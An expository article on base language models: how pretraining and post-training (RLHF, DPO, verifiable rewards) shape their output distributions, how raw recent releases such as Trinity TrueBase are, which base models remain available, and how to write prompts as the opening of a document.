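# Base language models outside the chat setting: how they are used and what they write

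## What a base model is and what chat training changes

A base model is a language model that has been through only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a neural network learns to predict how text continues. Given the opening of a document, it writes more of the document. Developers turn a base model into a chat model through post-training, which trains it to answer as an assistant. West and Potts (2025) point out in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that the vast majority of users only ever use chat models. The people who seek out base models are mostly writers, who want text that does not sound like an assistant, and researchers, who use them to simulate survey respondents or to study what a model has learned before post-training.

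### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. Developers fix the list of tokens before training starts. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the list for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and adds longer tokens, made by merging tokens that often occur next to each other, for a total of 50,257. Because the single bytes stay on the list, the model can assign a probability to any string, including misspellings and emoji.

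Given some text, the network outputs one probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these sum to one. That is the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5. The two-token continuation has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The factorisation is exact for any distribution over texts, but the network only estimates each factor and can take into account only a limited amount of earlier text (1,024 tokens for GPT-2).

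Pretraining minimises the average negative log probability of the tokens that really came next:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each position in a real document, the model incurs a loss that is higher the less probability it gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 for a token given probability 0.8 and 4.6 for a token given probability 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over a very large collection of text. GPT-2's collection was about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from readers.

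If 70% of the documents that reach a certain point continue one way and 30% another, the model's expected loss is lowest when it gives those continuations probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3, rather than putting all the probability on the more common one. The loss does not reward truth or usefulness as such, so the ideal result of pretraining is a model whose predictions match the distribution of the text it was fitted to, including its typos and crank theories.

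To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the next-token distribution, appends it, runs the network on the lengthened text and draws again. A setting called temperature can flatten or sharpen the distribution before each draw. The program stops at a length limit, or when it draws a special token that marks the end of a document. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different text on different runs. An odd token early on affects everything after it, since every later distribution depends on it.

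Predicting text accurately takes more than shallow mimicry. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the rest accurately requires knowing how to multiply. The essay also shows a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what each character knows and wants. The essay calls the characters that a model can simulate in this way "personas", including the implied author of a text as well as the people in it.

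### One question, several documents

Give a base model the single line "What is the capital of France?" and nothing else. On the web that line turns up in several kinds of document. A language-learning page goes on "Paris is the capital of France." A pub quiz goes on "What is the capital of Spain?" In a forum thread the next line might be a complaint that people should do their own homework. Each of these is a likely document, so each continuation gets a share of the probability. One can write the chance of an answer as a sum over kinds of document $d$:

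$$P(\text{Paris}\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_d P(d\mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{Paris}\mid d,\text{prompt})$$

As an invented example, suppose the prompt is a question about the capital of France. It could come from a quiz list (probability 0.5), a page that answers its own questions (0.3) or a forum thread (0.2), and "Paris" comes next in 10%, 80% and 10% of these cases, respectively. The model then answers "Paris" on 31% of runs (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), even though the fact is encoded in its weights. The network contains no explicit table of document types; the sum is a way to account for the single distribution it outputs.

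The sum also explains why small changes to a prompt matter so much. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that a prompt ending in "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" resembles a common text pattern, so "Paris" becomes a likely continuation with no special training. The added words shift nearly all the weight to documents that contain answers. This kind of wording helps much less when a request has several constraints, such as a reply in an exact data format with no additional text.

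Real cases resemble the invented one. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with similar requests about climate change and the big bang. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that base models tend to respond to a question by repeating it, adding further questions, supplying background, or answering it badly. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) calls such cases "completion traps". When one of its prompts asked for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, an overworked pre-med student, Google's Gemma-3-12B Base continued with a notice that good ideas would earn partial credit, as an exam sheet might. Prompts that ended by closing a block of code often produced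 no output, presumably because the document looked finished.

Even a very large base model can ramble. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on post-training, shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, a calendar of executive orders and a remark that 2009 began on a Thursday. A chat model, Tülu 3 405B, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The base model's continuation is reasonable by the standard of pretraining, because many web pages look like that.

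### What post-training does to the distribution

Post-training usually begins with supervised examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. This training uses the same loss as pretraining, but each document is now an instruction followed by a good response. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) explains that developers may compute the loss on both parts or on the response alone. Special markers in the text show where the instruction ends and the response begins.

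In the sum above, this training lowers the weight of quiz lists and forum threads whenever the prompt contains those markers. The model is still trained to match a distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe supervised training as reducing the divergence between the model and the examples, so if contractors answered a prompt in different ways, the best-fitting model would still spread its probability over those answers. But a few dozen people following one set of guidelines produce a much narrower range of text than the web contains.

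Preference training comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses instead of writing them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to a prompt and had them rank the lot. From the rankings they trained a reward model, a network that gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. For each pair with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

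$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a probability: equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the score reflects the leanings of a particular group, and Ouyang and colleagues say as much themselves.

The last step of RLHF trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Pushed to its limit, this would wreck the model as a generator of text. Korbak and colleagues show that the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best text (or on the few that tie for best). They stress that a perfect reward would not help: even if some text really were the best, nobody wants a model that can write only that one. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and maximise

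$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution $\pi$ has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The old distribution survives as a starting point, and the reward reweights it. Take two responses that were equally likely before, one of which scores a point higher. At $\beta=1$ their shares become 73% and 27%; at $\beta=0.2$ they become 99.3% and 0.7%. Responses with equal rewards keep their old odds, and a response that $\pi_0$ gave no probability still has none. (In InstructGPT $\pi_0$ is the model after supervised training, so the raw base model is already one step back.)

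Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF is essentially Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Their best argument is that reward maximisation degenerates without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, while methods that fit a target distribution work well without any reinforcement learning. However, a real training run only approximates this update, and the reward model is a stand-in for human preference whose errors a strong optimiser can exploit. How much variety chat models lose in practice therefore has to be measured.

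Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the preference loss and train directly on the pairs. This raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even while both responses become less likely and texts outside the pair become more likely.

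The newest rewards come from programs that check whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If a correct response earns 1 and any other earns 0, the formula multiplies the odds of each correct response over any incorrect one by $e^{1/\beta}$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the target approaches the starting distribution with all the wrong responses removed. Without the penalty, the earlier collapse result applies again, because every distribution over correct responses earns the same reward and nothing preserves the variety among them.

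OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Marks and colleagues take a related view: post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, out of the many that pretraining supplies. Anthropic's summary of their essay leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text. Lambert, too, thinks that post-training mostly draws out what is already in the base model. But he rejects the stronger claim that it teaches only style and format, because reinforcement learning on maths problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of tests. In the RLHF Book he estimates that reinforcement learning took about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1,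 a Chinese reasoning model, and he expects such shares to grow. Describing chat training as a thin layer over a base model is therefore less accurate in 2026 than it was in 2022.

### From GPT-2 to chat, and the word "unaligned"

The first widely used GPT models were base models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of the preceding text. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and customers who used it through OpenAI's programming interface had to write careful prompts to get it to perform tasks. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default there, though according to Kahn, customers could still choose the older GPT-3. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the assistant format the normal way to use a language model, and anyone who wants a base model now has to look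 for one.

The vocabulary of alignment came in with InstructGPT. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-3 models "aren't aligned with their users", and Ouyang and colleagues called the language-modelling objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely. They counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless.

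From this usage comes the habit of calling base models "unaligned". Here the word has a narrow sense: developers have not trained the model into an assistant role, and have not given it dedicated training to refuse requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) puts the first half plainly when it notes that base models are not trained to take turns or follow instructions. (The line has blurred somewhat, since the data in late pretraining now often include instructions.)

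"Base" describes how a model was trained, and its behaviour can't be inferred from that alone. A base model has no fixed hostility to anyone and can imitate a vicious forum post or a kind letter, depending on which the prompt makes likely. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Moving Toward Chat* describes it as mimicking the light and the dark side of the internet equally well. If the prompt is a transcript in which an assistant has been helpful several times, the model will often continue to be helpful. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that it may even decline a harmful request without having been trained to.

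## Which base models are available and how raw they are

A model released as "base" may already write somewhat like an assistant. One reason is that developers often mix instructions with good answers into the last part of pretraining. They also use language models to generate a growing share of the training text, and web crawls pick up chatbot output that people have posted. The "base" label doesn't rule out any of this, so someone who wants plain continuation has to check how the developer trained the model, or test it.

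### Mid-training and annealing

Developers usually keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, near its peak for most of a training run. Towards the end they lower it, a step called annealing, and shift the mix of training text towards the material they value most, such as maths, code and science. This last phase is called mid-training. Developers save their best data for it because smaller adjustments let the parameters settle, and little pretraining text comes afterwards to overwrite what the model learns.

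Developers can also include instruction data in mid-training, where even a small share amounts to a lot of text. If instructions with answers made up just 1% of a mid-training phase of 3 trillion tokens, they would total 30 billion tokens. OpenAI's supervised stage for InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 examples, which come to 13 million tokens even at a generous 1,000 tokens each. The hypothetical base model would have been trained on over 2,000 times as much instruction text as InstructGPT was in that stage, and its developer could still call it "base".

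Annealing alone, meaning a lower learning rate on ordinary web pages, would not obviously teach a model to take turns in a chat. Practitioners are nevertheless wary of annealed models. *Getting Started with Base Models*, an online guide for people who use these models directly, warns that annealing makes a base model less useful for that purpose, and lists Meta's Llama models as annealed.

### Trinity Large

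In early 2026, Arcee AI gave outsiders an unusual look at this process by releasing three checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) from a single training run. Its launch post, *Trinity Large*, describes a model with 400 billion parameters, pretrained on 17 trillion tokens in phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion. Trinity-Large-Base is the model after all 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is the model after the first 10 trillion, with no instruction data and no annealing. Preview is a lightly post-trained chat model. Arcee released TrueBase because, in its view, most "base" releases have some instruction data in their training.

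Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) divide the phases a little differently in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. They report sampling the 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion, in the ratio 13:4:3, which works out at about 11, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion. On either account, TrueBase stops within the first phase or exactly at its end, so it wasn't trained on the later mixes, which contained more maths and code. The team also lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, and then to a twentieth while they trained the model to handle longer texts.

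It is less clear whether Trinity-Large-Base saw instruction data. The launch post presents the absence of such data as a special feature of TrueBase, which suggests that Trinity-Large-Base had some. But the model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, lists "Instruction data: None". This may mean only that there was no separate instruction tuning. Sirovatka and colleagues describe the later phases as the same mixture with more maths and code, which fits either reading.

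The later checkpoint is much better at maths than the earlier one. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the earlier model solves 80.4% of a set of school maths problems (GSM8K) and 48.2% of a harder set (MATH-500), while Trinity-Large-Base solves 91.4% and 65.2%. Scores on trivia questions rise only from 81.0% to 83.3%, and scores on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, don't differ by more than the margin of error. One would expect large gains in maths from a training mix that moved towards maths. But the later checkpoint was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of annealing.

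A corpus described as having no instruction data can still contain synthetic text. DatologyAI, which prepared this corpus, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it: about 6.5 trillion from web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. For the web portion, it selected good documents and had them rephrased. Sirovatka and colleagues mention turning pages into question–answer pairs, making the tone more pedagogical and condensing the information. A question followed by a clear, patient answer is close to what a chat model produces, even if the developer doesn't call it instruction data.

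The report doesn't give the synthetic share for each phase, but its totals allow a rough estimate. If all the synthetic text went into the 20-trillion-token mix, it made up at least 40% of the mix, or 8 trillion tokens. Spread evenly, that would put about 4 trillion synthetic tokens into TrueBase's 10 trillion. Even if the 7 trillion tokens in the second and third phases were all synthetic, at least 1 trillion synthetic tokens would be left for the first phase. TrueBase is therefore raw with respect to the training schedule, but a sizeable part of its training data is machine-written prose.

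### A corpus without synthetic text

Microsoft took the opposite approach to data. In *MAI-Thinking-1*, its 2026 technical report on a reasoning model, Microsoft AI says that it used no text generated by language models in pretraining and made "an effort to avoid and remove AI-generated content" in the sources it collected. The language models it used to clean up pages could delete passages but not add any. After the main 30 trillion tokens, mid-training used another 3.55 trillion from filtered parts of the same corpus.

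"An effort" is the right phrase for the web portion, because Microsoft's web pages run up to September 2025, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT. By then a crawler would have collected chatbot transcripts, chatbot-written articles and pages quoting both. If enough of these survive the filters, chatbot transcripts become a likely source of a bare question, along with quiz lists and forum threads. Microsoft's filtering step for AI text suggests that it took the problem seriously, but doesn't show how much such text a typical corpus contains.

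MAI-Base-1, the base model underneath MAI-Thinking-1, isn't raw in the way TrueBase is. Its learning rate fell to a tenth of the peak during the main phase and further in mid-training. More than half of its pretraining tokens were code, against 15% for general web text and 3% for books and journals, so it might be of little use to a novelist, even if people wrote its sources. To choose the proportions, Microsoft trained many small models on different mixes and favoured the mixes whose models best predicted a collection of held-out texts. These included conversations between people and earlier AI models from internal tests, so the data could lean towards sources that help a model predict an assistant, even if the corpus excludes synthetic text.

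Outsiders can't check whether this had any effect. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) announced a private preview of the finished reasoning model on the company's Foundry platform and did not mention a download for MAI-Base-1.

### Testing for annealing

People who have a model but not its training data can probe it to see how raw it is. *Getting Started with Base Models* recommends trying random-number prompts and checking the probabilities the model gives to assistant-style dialogue.

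For the random-number test, the tester writes a document whose next word should be an arbitrary number, say between 1 and 100, and reads off the next-token distribution or counts a few hundred samples. Chat training tends to concentrate the probability on a few favourites. Entropy gives a convenient measure of the spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

An even spread over 100 numbers has an entropy of 6.6 bits. If one number takes half the probability and the other 99 share the rest equally, the entropy drops to 4.3 bits. Even an untouched base model probably won't reach 6.6 bits, because people who write down "random" numbers have favourites and the model has learned them. It is therefore better to compare the model's entropy with that of an older base model on the same prompts. Several prompts are better than one, since a single prompt may resemble a particular document.

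In the dialogue test, the tester gives the model a transcript in which an assistant replies in typical chatbot style, and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the reply. These probabilities multiply, so small differences per token become large over a whole reply. For a stock opening of six tokens, a model that assigns each token a probability of 0.6 would produce the whole opening in about one run in 21, compared with one in a million for a model that assigns each token 0.1.

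A stronger model predicts almost all text better, so the tester also needs a control, such as a forum reply by a person to the same question. Models with different vocabularies cut text into different tokens, which makes per-token figures misleading unless the tester converts them to figures per character or byte. (Microsoft avoided this problem in its own comparisons by evaluating models with identical tokenizers.)

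Neither test identifies a cause. A narrow spread of numbers could come from instruction data, synthetic text or many repetitions of the same pages. High probabilities on chatbot dialogue could come from instruction data added deliberately or from transcripts on the open web. The cause matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what pretraining on human text produces, but hardly matters to a writer, since the model will drift into an assistant's voice more readily either way.

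### What a user can get in late 2026

OpenAI once sold access to several base models but has gradually withdrawn them. The guide's list of good base models begins with code-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered mainly for writing code and has since retired. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists it as retired on Microsoft's cloud too. The guide also lists the base version of GPT-4, but says that only some researchers have private access to it.

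OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 base models in January 2024. Its *GPT-4 API general availability* named two replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and said the company had no plans to release new models publicly through its Completions interface, which takes plain text and continues it. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes these models as "not trained with instruction following" and says davinci-002's training data ends in September 2021. That was 14 months before ChatGPT appeared, so the data could not have included ChatGPT transcripts. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list, gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for both models, with small chat models as the suggested replacements. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* confirms 2026 shutdowns for fine-tuned versions of both. If OpenAI kept to the listed date, it no longer sells a base model to the public.

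What remains is open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and run. GPT-2 is still available and is free of chatbot text, but it is tiny by current standards. Among recent releases, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, includes a base version of its V4 Flash model in its public collection. The memory these models need is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one:

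| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 810 GB at 16 bits |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | 398 billion | 13 billion | about 800 GB at 16 bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 284 billion | 13 billion | about 280 GB at 8 bits |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 1 billion | about 1 billion | 0.8 GB at roughly 4 bits |

Trinity and DeepSeek V4 Flash are mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a small part of the network. This reduces the computation for each token but not the memory required, because the next token may need a different part. At 16 bits, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone would fill more than ten graphics processors with 80 GB each. Storing the weights at lower precision takes less memory but loses some accuracy. *Getting Started with Base Models* gives instructions for running the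 1-billion-parameter Llama on an ordinary computer with llama.cpp, a free program that doesn't require a graphics card.

Renting is easier when a host offers the right model. As of January 2026, the guide pointed to Hyperbolic for Llama 3.1 405B and to Together AI for Mixtral 8x7B, an older base model from the French company Mistral. The user also needs an interface that sends the prompt to the model unchanged, without the turn markers that a chat interface adds.

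Licences differ too. Arcee released TrueBase under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. Users have to log in, share contact details and accept Meta's licence to download the weights from its *Llama-3.1-405B* page. Meta's use policy also forbids presenting the model's output as written by a human, which matters to anyone who plans to publish fiction made with it.

### What researchers can't find out

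The strongest commercial models are released only after post-training. When one of them flatters users or overuses a phrase, outsiders can't run its base model on the same prompts to check whether it did so before post-training. Researchers can tune an open chat model to write plain text again, but this produces a new model instead of recovering the original base model. Most instead compare smaller or older pairs of base and chat models and assume that the result also applies to the commercial models.

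Microsoft's report includes a result that casts doubt on that kind of assumption. The company compared a pretraining mix heavy in science with one heavy in code. The science-heavy mix did better on a science test in small models and early in the training of models with 23 billion active parameters, but the code-heavy mix had overtaken it by the end of the larger runs. Although this result concerns data mixes rather than chat behaviour, it shows that the order of two training recipes can reverse with scale. The withdrawal of old models causes a different problem, because nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun published experiments on code-davinci-002.

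TrueBase makes a cleaner experiment possible. A laboratory could start from the 10-trillion-token checkpoint, anneal two copies on the same schedule, one with instruction data and one without, and run the random-number and dialogue tests on both. This would separate the effect of the lower learning rate from the effect of the instructions, at least for one model of this size. Both copies would still have learned from the synthetic text used before the checkpoint.

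## Writing a prompt as the beginning of a document

A user can ask a chat model for a story, but a base model may treat the request as part of an exam sheet, as Gemma did with Clara's troubles. The user therefore has to write the text that would normally come just before the story. Everything in the prompt, including typos, is evidence about what kind of document it is and who is writing it, and the continuation depends on that evidence.

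### Inferring the author

The earlier sum over kinds of document works just as well with authors. Let $a$ stand for a persona, the author or speaker whose text the model is in effect continuing. Then

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_a P(\text{next}\mid a,\text{prompt})\,P(a\mid\text{prompt})$$

The first factor describes how a given persona would go on from this point. The second is the persona's weight in light of the prompt, which Bayes' rule supplies:

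$$P(a\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_b P(\text{prompt}\mid b)\,P(b)}$$

As an invented example, suppose that only three personas are possible, and that the prompt begins with a header naming a literary prize.

| Persona | Weight before the header | Chance of writing the header | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum poster | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
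| Student | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
| Novelist | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.81 |

The products add up to 0.0062, and 0.0050 divided by 0.0062 is about 0.81. Even the novelist would write this header only one time in 20, but the header is strong evidence because the other two would write it far less often.

The new weights on the possible writers change what text is likely to come next. Suppose the novelist would open with a described scene 90% of the time, the student 20% and the forum poster 5%. Without the header, the chance of a scene is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 18%. With the header, it is about 75%.

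Bad prose under a prestigious header can undo the header's effect. Suppose the user adds a clumsy first sentence that the student and the forum poster are each ten times as likely to write as the novelist. After scaling, the products become 0.006 for the student, 0.006 for the forum poster and 0.005 for the novelist, whose probability falls to 29%.

The list of personas can also omit an important one. Publicists name literary prizes much more often than novelists do. If a publicist starts with a tenth of the novelist's weight but writes a header naming a prize half the time, ten times as often as the novelist, the two end up equally likely. A user who wanted a novel may then get a press release about one.

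### The translation experiments of 2021

Users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it, worked out many of these techniques by trial and error and shared them on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, turned this practice into a general method. They argue that a good prompt has to fit the wanted continuation and also make unwanted ones implausible.

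One example is a prompt with the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. When this fails, the model most often writes another French sentence, since French sentences usually come in paragraphs. It helps to add a line break after the sentence, or to change the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English", which rules out a longer passage. Quotation marks around the sentence also help, but a quoted line could still belong to a French dialogue. The most reliable version labels the French sentence "French:" and ends with "English:" on a new line, after which almost nothing but a translation makes sense.

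Reynolds and McDonell tested this colon format on a standard French–English set with two GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human reference, from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon format, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
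| Colon format, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon format, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Master translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The "master translator" prompt gives the French phrase, followed by a statement that a masterful translator flawlessly translates it. With no examples, this prompt outperforms OpenAI's format with ten examples on both models. The colon format, also without examples, does so only on Curie, the larger model.

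Many of the low scores seem to come from answers that weren't translations. With OpenAI's prompt and no examples, the models often wrote more French, or a row of underscores like a blank for a student to fill in. Such outputs score close to zero but don't measure how well the model can translate French. Reynolds and McDonell recommend reporting scores with and without these failures.

The evidence covers only one task, though, and OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, are higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat that test because of limits on the programming interface. When they tried to reproduce OpenAI's one-example result, their score on Babbage was also about 10 points lower than the published figure, so only comparisons within their own runs are safe.

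### Titles, bylines and dates

The easiest evidence to put in a prompt is the material published with a text, such as a title, byline, date, magazine name or chapter number. A date in the 1890s makes telephones rare and long sentences common in the continuation. The words "Chapter 1" imply that a long text follows, while a newspaper dateline implies a few hundred words. These cues work best when they agree. A prompt that combines a Victorian date with a web address suggests a modern page that reproduces an old text, and the continuation may include that page's footnotes.

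A name can replace a long description. Reynolds and McDonell suggest putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand instead of spelling out the criteria for an answer, because either name brings a set of views and assumptions with it. Survey researchers do something similar with ordinary people when they write a backstory for each simulated respondent. The drawback of a famous name is that the model has also learned from the many parodies and misattributed quotations on the web.

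The simplest way a frame can fail is that the model ends the document too early. If the model gives the end-of-document token a probability of 1% at every paragraph break, the chance of getting past 50 breaks is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. At 5% per break, it is about 8%. A frame that indicates a longer work lowers the probability of ending at each break. A user can also forbid the end token, but if the story is already finished, the model may continue with a copyright notice, reader comments or the next item in an anthology.

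Genre drift is slower and harder to notice. The header stays fixed while the continuation grows, and every generated sentence becomes further evidence of what kind of document this is. Two flat sentences of plot summary in a literary story make the text look more like a review or a study guide, which makes more summary likely. The user can cut the text back to the last good sentence and generate again, and programs such as Loom make this easy. Repeating the header seldom helps, because a second mention of the same prize adds little evidence and might make the text look like an advertisement.

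### Opening in the wanted style

A user can write the first paragraph in the desired style instead of describing the style. The paragraph shows rhythm, vocabulary, tense, point of view and punctuation in more detail than a header could. The model can also continue directly from it into the text the user wants. Descriptions of a style usually appear in criticism or writing advice, so a model given one may continue with that kind of text instead.

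The weakness of this method is that the model continues the prompt as written, including its flaws. If the draft looks hasty, the model predicts what a hasty writer would write next. If it repeats a phrase three times, a fourth repetition becomes likely, and two wrong dates in a historical essay make a third more likely. Correcting the prompt is therefore often more useful than adding to it.

An opening can also set a procedure for the rest of the text to follow. Reynolds and McDonell end some of their prompts with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." When a model is given a closed question, it normally has to choose its answer in the first token, after a single run of the network. Writing out a solution spreads the computation over many tokens, and each run can use the text produced so far.

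The opening of a prompt can lead a base model to write a worked solution, but that solution may contain mistakes. In one sample, the problem defines $f(x)$ as $x$ times $x$ and asks for $f(f(3))$. GPT-3 wrote a tidy solution that correctly gives $f(3)$ as 9 but then concludes that $f(f(3))$ is 27, when the right answer is 81.

Longer solutions also drift from the task, and may never state an answer in a usable form. Reynolds and McDonell have a program check, after each token, the probability the model assigns to the words "Thus, the correct answer is" coming next. When that probability peaks, the program inserts the phrase and the model completes it. They also use fill-in-the-blank templates, so that the model writes only a short stretch before fixed text returns it to the task.

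### Interviews and transcripts

A transcript makes the order of speakers predictable. If a line begins with an expert's name and a colon, the next words are very likely the expert's. The interview format also suggests that the answers should be several sentences long, informed and on topic.

Reynolds and McDonell describe a case where writing the beginning of a document works better than giving instructions. A user who wants thorough, simple explanations and honest corrections could list those three requirements. But a demand to be told about every error might also begin a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker grows exasperated. A lesson between a teacher and a student already implies thoroughness, simplicity and correction, so those qualities are more likely to last.

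Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) uses a question-and-answer transcript to lead GPT-3 through a procedure for handling lists. The questioner asks how to split a list, and the answerer suggests three parts. The questioner rejects this, remarks that the answerer's memory isn't very good and asks for a different method. The answerer then suggests stepping through the list item by item, and replies "Exactly!" when the questioner restates this as taking the first item and splitting it off.

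This makes it hard to tell how much GPT-3 contributed. Each question narrows the choices, and the last one almost contains the answer. A reader would also expect agreement in a friendly tutorial, whether or not the proposal is right. A fair test would ask the same questions but put a wrong proposal in the last one, then count how often the model still agrees.

When a prompt written as a transcript fails, it is usually because the model continues past the answer. It writes the interviewer's next question or introduces someone from the audience, because transcripts contain those things. The usual remedy is a stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the program end generation as soon as it appears. If the stop sequence is the interviewer's name, the program stops when the interviewer speaks again, but not when the model introduces a speaker with another name.

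A story can also introduce a speaker, but with more risk that the text will drift from its purpose. In one of Reynolds and McDonell's prompts, a narrator puts a question about making advanced AI safe to an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the best-qualified person, living or dead. In their sample, the machine chooses Elon Musk. The narrator expected a philosopher or a computer scientist, so he is surprised, and he then lists Musk's companies. An unexpected name makes a better story, so the choice is natural in fiction, but the prompt has already gone wrong as a way to get expert advice.

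### Lists of examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, made lists of solved examples the standard way to test a base model. It distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts by the number of examples they contain. The model's parameters don't change in any of these cases. Learning from the examples in a prompt is called in-context learning, and it doesn't carry over to other prompts.

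In the mixture formula, each example multiplies the weight of the documents in which it is likely. Suppose the odds that a document is a list of translations start at 1 to 1,000, and each example is three times as likely in such a list as in other documents. One example raises the odds only to 3 to 1,000. Ten examples multiply the starting odds by 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, which raises the probability that the document is a list of translations to about 98%. On this account, a long list of examples works because other kinds of documents are very unlikely to contain it.

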